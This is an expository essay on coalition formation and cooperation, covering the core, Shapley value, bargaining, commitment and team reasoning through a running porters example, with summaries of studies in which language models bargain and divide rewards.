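Porters who organise themselves have no one to run such a search for them. In *Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995), the agents share the work of assigning groups to tasks. They use an algorithm that they can stop at any time and that guarantees a result within a certain ratio of the best. *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998) extends this work and covers both tasks that one agent cannot do alone and tasks that a group does more efficiently.

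A simple rule for such agents is to form the group with the highest value per member first, then repeat with whoever is left. In the four-agent example, agent 4 would work alone and earn 45, and agent 2 would work alone and earn 40. Agents 1 and 3 could then earn 60 as a pair, for a total of 145. This is only 5 short of the best total, but agent 3 would have been more useful to agent 4.

Sandholm and colleagues object that the earlier algorithms they examined search too few structures to guarantee anything about the best possible structure. An algorithm that considers only small groups, for example, can at most guarantee a result close to the best structure made of small groups. That may be good enough for porters, who have little use for teams as large as fifteen.

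### Learning what a partner can do

So far we have assumed that agents know what each coalition is worth. In practice, they rarely observe the value of every coalition and have to learn from noisy payoffs, as *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) points out. Asking possible partners how good they are may not help, because they have a reason to exaggerate.

*Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) studies agents that learn about each other by working together. In its example, a good carpenter needs an electrician and can choose between two. She thinks the first is good with probability 0.3, medium with 0.4 and bad with 0.3. For the second, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A successful ambitious project pays 1,000, a successful moderate one pays 500, and a failed project pays nothing. The ambitious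 project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the electrician is good, 0.4 if medium and 0.1 if bad. For the moderate project, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

An ambitious project with the second electrician has an expected value of (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) × 1,000 = 540. A moderate one is worth 415, and the best project with the first electrician is worth 430. So the carpenter tries an ambitious project with the second electrician, and it fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this electrician is good drops from 0.5 to 0.22, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.39 each. The best project with the second electrician is now a moderate one worth about 391, so the carpenter should switch to the first electrician, with whom the best project is still worth 430.

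An agent that looks only one job ahead may never discover a good partner. Suppose Ada earns £30 an evening with Ben, whom she knows well. She has never worked with Cleo, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they would make an excellent team and she would earn £45, and a 70 per cent chance that she would earn £20. Her expected earnings with Cleo are 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 20 = £27.50, so for a single evening she should choose Ben.

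If Ada is choosing for two evenings, she should try Cleo first. If Cleo turns out to be excellent, Ada stays with her, and if not, she goes back to Ben. The second evening is then worth 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 30 = £34.50, which brings the total to £62, compared with £60 for two evenings with Ben. Over ten evenings, trying Cleo first is worth £338, compared with £300 for staying with Ben.

This assumes that one evening is enough to judge Cleo, that Ben will take Ada back, and that Cleo's terms stay the same. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier expect capable agents to demand a larger share once others recognise their ability. If Cleo did this, leaving Ada with £35 an evening, trying her would be worthwhile only if at least two more evenings followed.

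Computing the best plan exactly is usually infeasible, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compare several shortcuts. In one, the agent scores each partnership by its expected value plus the expected gain from learning the partner's true ability. That information has value only if it would change the agent's choice. For Cleo it is worth 0.3 × (45 − 30) = £4.50, which raises her score to £32, ahead of Ben's £30.

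The shortcuts were tested in simulations where five or ten agents repeatedly formed firms to bid for software projects. Each agent knew the others' professions but not how good they were. With ten agents and lengthy negotiations, agents using one of the shortcuts earned about three quarters of what fully informed agents earned. They remained unsure about most of the others, but they only needed to know enough to choose well.

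Agents that considered only the immediate payoff usually did badly. Two agents with different professions earned no more as a pair than they would have earned alone, so these agents had no reason to pair up, even though a pair could grow into a profitable larger team. An agent should consider going alone, but if it will face the same choice again, it should also consider what a partnership may lead to.

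The simulated agents knew how likely each project was to succeed with any given mix of abilities, and had to learn only who had which ability. Ada may also have to find out how much a strong partner helps with a table.

When agents revise their estimates, a stable coalition structure may become unstable. *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation* (2026) looks for a new stable structure that requires as few agents as possible to change coalition, assuming that each change has a cost. If Ada leaves Ben to work with Cleo, who has been working alone, this counts as one change, even though Ben loses his partner.

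## Dividing the gain so that no member wants to leave

Once Ada has found partners, they have to agree on who gets what. Suppose a touring orchestra pays the porters to unload its lorry. A porter working alone can't lift anything on it and earns nothing. Any two can earn £60, and all three can earn £80.

An equal split of the £80 gives each porter £26.67. Ada and Ben then have £53.33 between them, but they could earn £60 without Cleo. Paying Ada and Ben £30 each would remove their reason to leave, but Cleo would get only £20. She could then offer Ada £35 to work with her instead and keep £25, so both would be better off and Ben would get nothing.

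### The core

A division is in the core if no group could earn more by itself than its members get under the division. If N is the set of all agents and xᵢ is agent i's share, the conditions are

Σ xᵢ over all i in N = v(N)

Σ xᵢ over all i in S ≥ v(S), for every coalition S

Here every pair of porters must get at least £60, so the three pairs' shares must add up to at least £180. That sum counts each porter twice, so the three porters need at least £90 in total, but they have only £80. The core is therefore empty, and under any division some pair would gain by leaving.

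The equal split would still pass the test of Nash stability, because a porter who left alone would earn nothing.

*Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) gives the general condition, proved by Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley, for the core to be non-empty. If each porter spends half the evening in each of the two pairs he or she could join, each pair works half the time and earns £30, which makes £90 in total. The core is non-empty exactly when no part-time arrangement like this would earn more than everyone working together.

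### The Shapley value

The core concerns what groups could get elsewhere. To reward members for what they contribute, a group can use the Shapley value. It gives each agent its marginal contribution, which is the amount it adds to the group's earnings when it joins, averaged over all orders in which the agents could join. With n agents, agent i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

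where S ranges over all the groups without i. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The first porter to join adds nothing, the second adds £60 and the third adds £20. Each porter is equally likely to be in any of these positions, so each gets (0 + 60 + 20)/3 = £26.67. This is the equal split, which isn't stable.

The Shapley value can be unstable even when a stable division exists. Suppose that only Cleo can drive the lorry to the loading bay. She can earn £60 with either Ada or Ben, a third porter adds nothing, and Ada and Ben earn nothing without her. Ada contributes only if she joins after Cleo and before Ben, which happens in one of the six possible orders, so her Shapley value is £10. Ben's is also £10, and Cleo's is £40. Ada and Cleo would then get £50 together, but they could earn £60 without Ben. The only division in the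 core gives Cleo all £60, because she can always replace one partner with the other.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives the same shares for a total of 1, and contrasts what agents contribute on average with what they can insist on. Ada should check the core to see whether her partners will stay. The Shapley value seems a fairer reward for her work, since the job needs either her or Ben.

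According to *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026), the Shapley value is always in the core if the game is convex. A game is convex if an agent always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one within it. The original lorry game isn't convex, because Cleo adds £60 by joining Ada alone but only £20 by joining Ada and Ben.

### The least bad division

If the core is empty, every division gives some smaller group less than it could earn on its own. The least core is the set of divisions that make the largest such shortfall as small as possible, and so give members the least reason to leave. For the porters it contains only the equal split, which leaves each pair £6.67 short of what it could earn alone.

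*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) proposes using the least core to divide payment among people whose work a language model uses to produce an answer or a video. The method uses language models to find groups that a proposed division underpays, then adjusts the division. In a test on web pages, it took about a tenth as many model calls as other methods.

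They also show that a few wrong estimates can make a stable division impossible. Suppose there are 40 creators, and a group can produce the whole value if and only if it includes all of the first 20. Dividing the payment among those 20 is then stable. But suppose the estimate wrongly implies that the other 20 could also produce the whole value without them. The estimate is wrong about fewer than one in a million groups, yet both halves can now claim the full payment, and any division gives one of them at most half of it.

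### A fine for excluding a colleague

Now suppose the hall adopts a group norm that fines any pair £10 for excluding the third porter. A pair's earnings fall to £50, so the trio needs only £75 to keep every pair from leaving. It has £80, so the core is no longer empty. The core contains every division in which nobody gets more than £30, which means nobody gets less than £20.

| Rule | A pair earns | The trio needs | The trio has | Stable divisions |
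|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | £60 | £90 | £80 | None |
| **£10 fine on pairs** | £50 | £75 | £80 | Between £20 and £30 each |
| **£60 fine on pairs** | £0 | £0 | £80 | Any, even £80 for one porter |
| **£10 bonus for the trio** | £60 | £90 | £90 | £30 each |

The £10 fine makes leaving worse without making staying any better. Ada and Ben each get £26.67 under an equal split, but without the rule they could have had £30 each as a pair. With a fine of £60, Ada could take all the money, and Ben and Cleo would still have no better alternative. So the fact that nobody wants to leave a group is not evidence that its members are well served.

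The hall could reply that the fine protects Cleo, and that the porters earn £80 in total instead of £60. This is a good argument for the rule, but it depends on how the money is divided, which the core alone can't settle. The Shapley value, in contrast, stays at £26.67 whatever the fine, because a fine reduces what the second porter adds and increases what the third adds by the same amount.

The smallest fine that works is £6.67, each pair's shortfall under the equal split. It also works only if the porters expect to pay it. If the hall catches only half of the pairs that break the rule, a £10 fine costs each of those pairs £5 on average. A pair can then expect £55 from leaving. The trio would need £82.50 to keep every pair in, which is more than it earns, so the core is empty again.

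### Rules that forbid or require certain groups

An organisation can also ban some groups outright. *Constrained Coalition Formation* (Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, 2011) describes such rules with lists of required groups, forbidden groups and allowed sizes. A feasible coalition must have an allowed size and contain at least one whole required group but no whole forbidden group.

In their example, a client wants to hire some of eight web-service providers. It accepts only coalitions that include providers 1, 5 and 8, or 2, 5 and 7, or 5, 7 and 8. From experience, it rejects any coalition that includes 1, 2 and 3, or 2, 3 and 5. Only 44 of the 255 possible coalitions are feasible.

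To list these without checking all 255, the algorithm picks a provider, say 1, and handles coalitions with and without it separately. For coalitions with 1, it deletes 1 from every required and forbidden group, so that "1, 5 and 8" becomes "5 and 8". For coalitions without 1, it drops every group that contains 1. It repeats this with other providers until it can list the remaining coalitions directly. With 30 agents, this took less than 1 per cent of the time needed to check every coalition. With 100 constraints, using this method to search for the best coalition structure took 0.002 per cent of the time an earlier algorithm needed.

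The example also shows that feasible coalitions may not combine to cover every provider. Every required group includes provider 5, so two separate coalitions can't both be feasible. A coalition of all eight providers isn't feasible either, because it includes 1, 2 and 3. Rahwan and colleagues require every coalition in a structure to be feasible, so by their definition these providers have no feasible structure. The client needs only one coalition, so a program should let the other providers stay idle.

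A ban also changes which groups can threaten to leave. Rahwan and colleagues leave the study of the core under such rules to later research. In the lorry game, suppose a safety rule requires every team to include a first-aider, and only Cleo is qualified. This gives Cleo the strongest bargaining position, because Ada and Ben can no longer leave together, but either can leave with Cleo. Ada and Cleo must therefore get at least £60 between them, so Ben gets at most £20. By the same reasoning, Ada gets at most £20, which leaves at least £40 for Cleo.

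This assumes that Ada and Ben can't break the rule. If they can break it and pay a fine, the pair should be counted as earning £60 minus the fine. A fine of £10 would leave the core empty, because Ada and Ben could get at most £20 each and Cleo at most £30. No division is stable unless the fine is at least £20.

### What an agent should accept

When agreements are binding, what each agent gets can depend on who makes the offers. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) analyses three legislators who divide a dollar. In the porters' version, they divide £80 by majority vote. Ada makes the first proposal, Ben makes the second if hers fails, and Cleo makes the third if his fails too. If all three proposals fail, they get the fallback payoffs in the last row.

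| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada's proposal** | £80 | £0 | £0 |
| **Ben's proposal** | £10 | £70 | £0 |
| **Cleo's proposal** | £10 | £0 | £70 |
| **No agreement** | £10 | £20 | £30 |

We can see why these are the best proposals by working backwards from Cleo's, which comes last. We assume that a porter who would get the same either way votes yes. Cleo needs one vote besides her own and can get Ada's for £10, because that is all Ada would get without an agreement. Ada therefore expects £10 if Ben's proposal fails, so Ben can also buy her vote for £10. That would leave Cleo with nothing if Ada's proposal fails, so Ada can get Cleo's vote without offering her anything. Cleo has the best fallback and would do very well in the last round, but neither helps her if an earlier proposal passes.

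Real people might reject an offer of nothing. If Ada isn't sure how Cleo will respond, she would be wise to offer Cleo a few pounds, or to offer something to both colleagues.

Delay also affects what each member should accept. In the game with the £10 fine, suppose the porters draw lots to decide who makes an offer. If someone refuses, all the amounts shrink by 10 per cent and they draw again. A porter who expects the trio to form can expect a third of £80 on average, which is worth £24 after one refusal. Ada should therefore accept £24 or more. If she makes the offer, she should give the others £24 each and keep £32, since a pair would leave her only £26.

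Ada's £32 is more than the £30 she can receive in the core, so Ben and Cleo would gain by leaving together if their agreement didn't bind them. If a refusal cost only 5 per cent, Ada would have to offer them £25.33 each and would keep £29.33, which would put the division in the core. Impatient partners accept smaller offers, and whoever makes the offer benefits.

Without the fine, porters who always expected a trio would each accept £24, and the proposer would do better by choosing one partner and keeping £36. But if everyone always formed pairs, each porter could expect £20 on average and would accept £18, so the proposer would do better by choosing both partners. The proposer does equally well with one partner or two when each accepts £20, the amount a third porter adds. The proposer then keeps £40 and chooses both partners a third of the time, and each porter can expect £22.22 before the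 draw. The fine raises this to £26.67 by ensuring that the trio forms, so in this version all three porters have a reason to vote for the fine in advance.

### Offers by language models

Language models seem to guard against refusal more than they need to. In *How does AI Distribute the pie*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested them in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. The models offered a large share of the total, and even more when they faced a human. Some made very generous offers, and their reasoning showed that this was because of the risk of refusal.

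Agents that make cautious offers do not always earn less. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models with 216 people and with specialised statistical agents. The language models made more conservative offers than people did but earned about as much overall. The statistical agents earned the most, although others often rejected their aggressive proposals. Agents can also write their own binding contracts, but in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents did poorly at this when their situations were asymmetric.

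In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) studied games in which a model played three representatives, each trying to get the most for its own group. One representative chose a single offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group got a fallback payoff. GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests under two conditions. Majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, and each of those 15 made one group worse off than the fallback. When the vote had to be unanimous, two offers passed, and both benefited all three groups.

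A veto thus prevented losses but rarely produced a good agreement. In a later experiment with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, one game had these payoffs:

| | Proposer | Party that made a request | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan requested** | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| **Plan offered** | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| **Another plan** | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| **Fallback** | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second party vetoed the offer, so the proposer got 41 points when it could have had 57. In all 60 games, the party that stood to lose had requested a plan that would benefit everyone. Proposers offered such a plan in only six. When they could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, they offered one in 31. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so choosing at random would have produced such an offer about as often. The voters approved every offer that benefited all three groups and vetoed every other one.

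### A mediator that suggests compromises

A mediator outside the group can make the proposals instead. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, used GPT-3.5 as the mediator for 10 to 1,000 simulated agents. Each agent had an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming, and no money was involved. Each started in a coalition of its own. The mediator repeatedly picked two coalitions and suggested a sentence of at most 15 words that they could merge around. A program converted the sentences into lists of numbers to measure how close they were in meaning. The process ended when more than half of the agents had joined one coalition.

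The agents reached agreement after about five suggestions on average when the mediator wrote ten sentences and chose the one closest to a weighted average of the two positions. They needed 7.5 suggestions when the mediator wrote only one sentence, and 41.8 when the sentences were random. The mediator's choice of sentence clearly helped, but the agents were simple formulas, so the experiment doesn't show that people or language models would agree as readily.

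The agents also accepted sentences by a lower standard than the core's. An agent approved a sentence if it was closer to the agent's ideal than the status quo was, even if the agent's present coalition had a better one. In some runs, members could leave a coalition only if enough of its members approved, which further restricted who could break away. When agents also followed the acceptance rule strictly, some runs still had no majority coalition after 10,000 suggestions.

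### Language models dividing a reward

A group of language models may have no gain to divide. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested six pairs of different models on 32 tasks. On most tasks, the pairs achieved less than their stronger member did alone. On those tasks, no division of the reward can keep the stronger model from leaving, because it could get more alone than the pair gets in total.

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to get self-interested language-model agents to cooperate by paying each other. Before acting, an agent considers whether its action would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers a payment. After the task, the agents estimate what each contributed and negotiate the final division.

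In the simplest test, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can open a door and earn 10. Their joint gain is 9 and each has a Shapley value of 4.5, so the agent at the door should pay the other 5.5. Agents based on DeepSeek-V3 always failed when they couldn't negotiate, and succeeded only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. When they reasoned about payments only before acting, they cooperated but often divided the gain unfairly. With the full method, they cooperated and came close to the Shapley division.

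The next test was a game in which four heroes fight a monster. Attacking earns a hero 2 points, while healing others or drawing the monster's attacks earns only 0.5, although the team needs all three. With the full method, the heroes shared the protective work more evenly. Their shares of the reward differed from the researchers' target by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 2.4 percentage points for agents that reasoned only before acting. But the heroes had contributed almost equally, so giving each a quarter of the reward would have missed the target by only 2 percentage points. The game is therefore a weak test of how well the method handles unequal contributions.

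Agents in a simulated software company also divided the reward for two programs. The researchers worked out a fair range for each of six roles from the code, decisions, documents and bug fixes that role had produced. Seven of the 12 shares fell within these ranges. For one program, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25 per cent. The officer's fair range was 5 to 11.7 per cent, and the programmer's was 30.9 to 47.1. While negotiating over the other program, the programmer argued, "Without me, no app exists." Every member of a minimal coalition can make the same claim, so it can't settle how to divide the reward.

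Hua and colleagues' formula for the final division has a similar problem. It uses only what an agent adds to the full group, instead of averaging what it adds across all the smaller groups it could join. For the porters, this gives £20 each and leaves £20 of the £80 unassigned. With the £10 fine, it gives £30 each, or £90 in total, which is more than they have. The agents in the tests also had no rival group to join, so the results don't show whether the divisions would have lasted.

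### Earning less because of a label

The division can also depend on who the members appear to be. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three, in which any two or all three could agree on how to divide 12 points. Each opponent was labelled to the players as human or AI, but all of them were human.

The core of this game is empty, because any two players can take all 12 points by themselves, and the three would need 18 points to give every pair at least 12. Even so, about 58 per cent of agreements included all three players, so people evidently don't always leave someone out when doing so would earn them more.

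In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled as human. They were part of the final agreement less often (83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent), but this explained only 29 per cent of the gap. The rest came from smaller shares when they were included. The gap was almost the same when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person, so someone who sends a program to bargain for them may get a worse deal even if it bargains as well as they would.

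## Whether to do one's part when others may not do theirs

Suppose Ada and Ben have agreed to move a piano together and how to share the money. Ada still has to decide whether to turn up. Moving the piano is worth 4 to her if Ben comes. She could instead stack chairs alone, which is worth 3 for certain. If she waits for Ben and he doesn't come, she gets nothing, because someone else will have taken that job by then.

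### How sure the agent must be

If Ben comes with probability p, waiting for him has an expected value of 4p. This exceeds 3 only if p is above 0.75, so Ada should stack chairs even if she thinks Ben is 70 per cent likely to come.

With more partners the requirement becomes stricter, because all of them have to come. If success is worth g, the safe alternative s and failure nothing, and n partners decide independently, each must come with a probability of at least

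(s/g)^(1/n)

| Partners who must all come | How likely each must be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 10 | 97% |

The partners' decisions may not be independent. If three porters share a car, they all come or all stay away, and Ada needs to be only 75 per cent sure that the car will come.

Spare partners have the opposite effect. If either Ben or Cleo would be enough, Ada can ask both, and each needs to be only 50 per cent likely to come. The chance that neither comes is then 25 per cent.

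Ben faces the same choice, so he too will come only if he thinks Ada is at least 75 per cent likely to. Even if Ada knows that he is strong, punctual and wants to move the piano, she should expect him to stay away if she believes he puts her chance of coming at 60 per cent, and then she should stay away too. They may end up stacking chairs for a payoff of 3, although both wanted to move the piano for 4.

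### Promises, first moves and conditional commitments

A promise helps if people who mean to come are more likely to make it. Suppose Ada thinks Ben is 60 per cent likely to come. If he means to come, he will promise to 95 per cent of the time. If he doesn't, he will still promise to 40 per cent of the time, to avoid an argument. Once he has promised, the probability that he will come is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.16), or 78 per cent, which is just enough. If Ben would make the same promise either way, she learns nothing from it. He might promise either way if he gains from her waiting at the piano, for example because it leaves more chairs for him.

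A promise is more useful to Ada if Ben has to pay her an amount c when he fails to come. Waiting for him is then worth 4p + c(1 − p) to her, and the threshold falls to (3 − c)/(4 − c), which is 50 per cent when c is 2. The payment also makes staying away less attractive to Ben, so Ada has reason to raise her estimate of p.

Ada could also go first, where Ben can see her. Once she is standing at the piano, Ben no longer has to guess what she will do, and he gets 4 by joining her and 3 by stacking chairs. She must still be 75 per cent sure that he will join her, but that now depends only on whether he can see her, is free to come and really prefers the piano.

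A conditional commitment can remove the threshold. Suppose the porters put up a sheet that binds those who sign it only if everyone needed has signed by noon. If Ada signs, she gets 4 if the others sign too, and otherwise she is free to stack chairs and gets 3. Signing is therefore never worse for her than refusing, however unreliable the others are. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, describe international treaties that work like this, taking effect only when a certain number of nations have ratified them.

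The sheet works only if someone enforces it, since otherwise a signature is just another promise. The wording also matters, because if two porters each agree to go once the other has gone, neither will go.

### High and Low

Now suppose Ada and Ben can't communicate, and there are no chairs to stack. They can take the table out by the ramp or by the stairs. The ramp is better, but they must both go to the same one.

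| | Ben goes to the ramp | Ben goes to the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada goes to the ramp** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ada goes to the stairs** | 0 | 6 |

Each number is the value of the outcome to both of them. Game theorists call this the High-Low game, with the ramp as High and the stairs as Low. It resembles the lift with matching buttons, except that one match is better than the other.

Almost everyone finds it obvious that both porters should choose High, but it is hard to say why. Each porter's best reply is to match the other's choice. Ada should therefore choose High if she thinks the probability that Ben will do so is above 6/16, or 37.5 per cent. But what Ben will do depends on what he expects her to do. Gold and Sugden point out that even if both are perfectly rational, and this is common knowledge, it follows only that each will choose the best reply to what they expect the other to do,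 which need not be High.

If Ada assumed that Ben was equally likely to choose either option, High would be worth 5 to her and Low 3. But this treats Ben's choice as random, when she knows that he is thinking as hard as she is.

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) used the same numbers to raise a problem for act-utilitarianism, the moral theory that each agent should do whatever has the best overall consequences in the circumstances. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The world is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Suppose neither pushes. Each has done what the theory requires, because pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. Yet the result is 4 worse than it could have been. The numbers measure what is good overall, so selfishness does not explain the loss.

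Regan considers several solutions, including the philosopher J. L. Mackie's argument that well-informed agents of goodwill who know they are on the same side will choose the best combination. Regan replies that common sense may require them to do so, but act-utilitarianism does not, because it requires Whiff not to push if Poof isn't pushing.

Another suggestion is that two agents in identical positions must do the same thing, and that it is better for both to push than for neither to. Regan answers with a case in which the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, so the best result requires agents in identical positions to act differently. An agreement to push doesn't solve the problem either, because if both break it, each has still done what was best given that the other broke it.

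When neither agent pushes, something seems to have gone wrong, even though neither has acted wrongly. Frank Jackson wrote in *Group Morality* (1987) that in other such examples something wrong is done, not merely suffered as in a flood. Dietz quotes this remark in *What We Together Ought to Do* (2016) and concludes that the pair is at fault. On his view, the two together have a decisive reason to push, and that reason belongs to the group.

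Dietz doesn't infer that each should push regardless, since Whiff would cause a disaster by pushing if Poof didn't. Similarly, if two people ought to paint a house together and one abandons the job, there is no point in the other continuing to mix the paint. The philosopher Christopher Woodard disagrees, holding that a person may have some reason to do their part even when the others won't do theirs. To explain why High seems obviously right, his *Group-Based Reasons for Action* appeals to reasons that come from what a group could do. But mixing paint that nobody will use seems a waste of time, so Dietz's view is more convincing. It doesn't solve Ada's original problem, though, because she must still find out whether Ben will do his part.

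### Cooperating with whoever else is cooperating

Regan's own theory tells each agent to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, and to produce the best results possible given what everyone else does. He breaks this down into five steps, which for Ada would be:

1. Be ready to do her part in the best joint plan.
2. Work out who else is ready, understands the situation and can tell who the other cooperators are.
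3. Work out what the remaining people will do.
4. Find the best plan for the cooperators, given what the others will do.
5. Do her part in that plan.

If Ada and Ben both follow these steps successfully, they recognise each other as cooperators, see that the ramp is the best plan for the two of them and go there. If Ben is heading for the stairs whatever Ada does, she is the only cooperator, and her best plan is to join him there.

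The principle also works for large groups. In another of Regan's cases, there are 100 agents, and a benefit worth 110 requires at least 60 of them to take part. Any agent that doesn't take part produces 1 by itself. What the cooperators should do depends on how many there are:

| Cooperators | What the others do | Best plan for the cooperators | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70** | All 30 work alone | 60 take part and 10 work alone | 150 |
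| **55** | All 45 work alone | All work alone | 100 |
| **55** | 5 take part and 40 work alone | All take part | 150 |

With 70 cooperators, any ten could be the ones who work alone, so the principle doesn't determine what a particular agent should do. The cooperators need some further way to choose the ten, just as twelve people waiting for a lift that holds eight need a way to choose who rides.

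Regan proves that no traditional theory, which judges only what agents finally do, can guarantee that the agents who follow it will together produce the best possible results. His own theory also requires certain attitudes and beliefs. If Poof, an agent in one of Regan's examples, pushes his button only because he wrongly thinks it will benefit him, the result may be excellent, but he isn't cooperating.

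The second step is the difficult one. Ada and Ben must identify each other correctly, because if each mistakes the other for a non-cooperator, both may go to the stairs, and the original problem returns. But Ben is a cooperator only if he correctly identifies Ada as one, and whether she is one depends in turn on whether she correctly identifies him. Regan also worries that Ada may have to know what Ben will finally do before she can count him as a cooperator. If she knew that, she could choose the best reply without the theory.

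Regan argues that the idea is not circular, and he does not require endless levels of mutual belief. It is enough if each cooperator has the right motives, understands the situation, knows that the others do too, and has no false beliefs at the higher levels. This plausibly describes what successful cooperators have in common, but it gives Ada less help in deciding whether Ben is one of them.

Dietz objects that Regan's theory still doesn't explain what is wrong when two uncooperative agents both choose Low. They fail Regan's test because they have the wrong attitude. But because each agent is uncooperative, Regan would have to agree that the other is right to choose Low.

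### Reasoning as a team

Gold and Sugden set out a way of reasoning in which an agent starts by asking what the group should do. They call it team reasoning. Let S be a group, U a measure of how well the group does, and A a plan that gives every member an action. A member can then reason as follows:

1. I am a member of S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that each member identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that each member wants U to be as high as possible.
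4. It is common knowledge in S that A, and no other plan, makes U as high as possible.
5. So I should do my part in A.

Someone who identifies with a group thinks of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. Ada's group is herself and Ben, and its objective, U, is 10 if both go to the ramp, 6 if both go to the stairs and 0 if they go to different places. The best plan is for both to go to the ramp, so Ada goes there. She doesn't have to predict what Ben will do before she chooses.

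The reasoning applies to her only if it also applies to Ben, because its premises concern both of them. If it is valid, and Ben is rational enough to follow it, she can expect him at the ramp rather than merely hope he will come. In a group of one, the same steps are ordinary individual reasoning.

Team reasoning also gives an answer in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests conflict. In Gold and Sugden's version, each of two players gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who asks "what should I do?" therefore defects, but may cooperate if she asks "what should we do?" instead. Gold and Sugden hold that a player can't use both questions to reach a decision, because the agent is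 the individual in the first and the group in the second.

### When only some members reason as a team

Ada may not know whether Ben thinks of the two of them as a team. The economist Michael Bacharach assumed that each member of a group thinks this way with some probability ω, independently of the others. A member who does, called a team reasoner, looks for the instruction that would give the best result on average if every team reasoner followed it and everyone else behaved as usual.

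Suppose that porters who don't reason as a team always take the stairs, out of habit. If the instruction to team reasoners is to use the ramp, the expected value of U is

10ω² + 6(1 − ω)²

The first part covers the case in which both people are team reasoners, and the second covers the case in which neither is. If only one is, they end up in different places and get nothing. An instruction to use the stairs always gives 6. The ramp is better when ω is above 0.75. It gives 6.64 when ω is 0.8 but 5.44 when ω is 0.7, so at 0.7 even committed team reasoners should take the stairs.

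If the others choose at random instead, the ramp is the better instruction for any ω above zero. Ada therefore needs to know both how many people aren't thinking as a team and how those people choose.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the players get 6 in total if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does. If U is this total, a team reasoner should cooperate whatever ω is. Bacharach used this approach to explain why some people cooperate and others defect in the same experiment. Gold and Sugden cite a review by David Sally, which found that typically 40 to 50 per cent of people cooperated when they played once, anonymously and for money. This only weakly supports Bacharach's theory, because a suitable ω can make it fit almost any rate of cooperation. Players who care as much about the other's payoff as about their own would also cooperate.

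### Who counts as "we", and what "we" want

Ada can use team reasoning to decide what to do once she identifies with a group, but she belongs to many groups. She is a porter, an employee of the hall and one of the people in the building. Theorists disagree about what entitles her to think as a member of one of them.

According to Bacharach, nothing requires a person to reason as a member of a group. Whether someone sees a situation as a problem for "us" is a psychological fact and not a choice, although some situations make it more likely. This may be true of people, but it doesn't help a programmer decide when a software agent should reason this way. Others hold that morality or rationality can require group reasoning. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that morality requires us to identify with a community that includes everyone, but she admits she has no argument that rationality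 requires it too.

In Sugden's version of team reasoning, members do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will reason in the same way. That belief might come from a public commitment or from experience, as when people give directions to strangers because they live where people generally do. Butterfill (2022) notes in *Lecture 08* that, on Sugden's account, members don't have to agree to form a team, but they must be confident of one another. This version seems the safest for Ada, but it helps her least when she doesn't know Ben.

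A group norm can provide part of what is missing. The house rule names the porters as a group and gives them a result to aim at, so they don't have to work out who "we" are. But Ben may know the rule and still think only about his own evening.

The group's objective, U, can also be hard to define when members' interests differ. In High-Low, U is obvious because the members want exactly the same thing. Suppose instead that one plan is worth 9 to Ada and 1 to Ben, while another is worth 4 to each. The first has the higher total, but the second gives more to whoever gets least. Members who use team reasoning can't choose between the plans until someone has decided how to combine their interests into U. If Ada decides, team reasoning may lead Ben to do his part in a plan that gives him a tenth of the gain.

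A defender can reply that ordinary decision theory also takes an agent's preferences as given. This reply is fair when a group already has shared aims, but it is less convincing for two strangers, who each have preferences but may have no common ranking of outcomes.

Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, adds that people can think of themselves as parts of one agent and still treat each other as tools. In his example, one cook keeps a broken oven door shut by dragging the other to it and handcuffing them there. That might help get dinner cooked, but it isn't cooperation. Blomberg thinks the single-agent view of cooperation can be rescued if the members aim at what a properly functioning single body would do, with themselves as its parts. A designer of team-reasoning agents could also forbid them to force each other.

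### Telling team reasoning apart from its rivals

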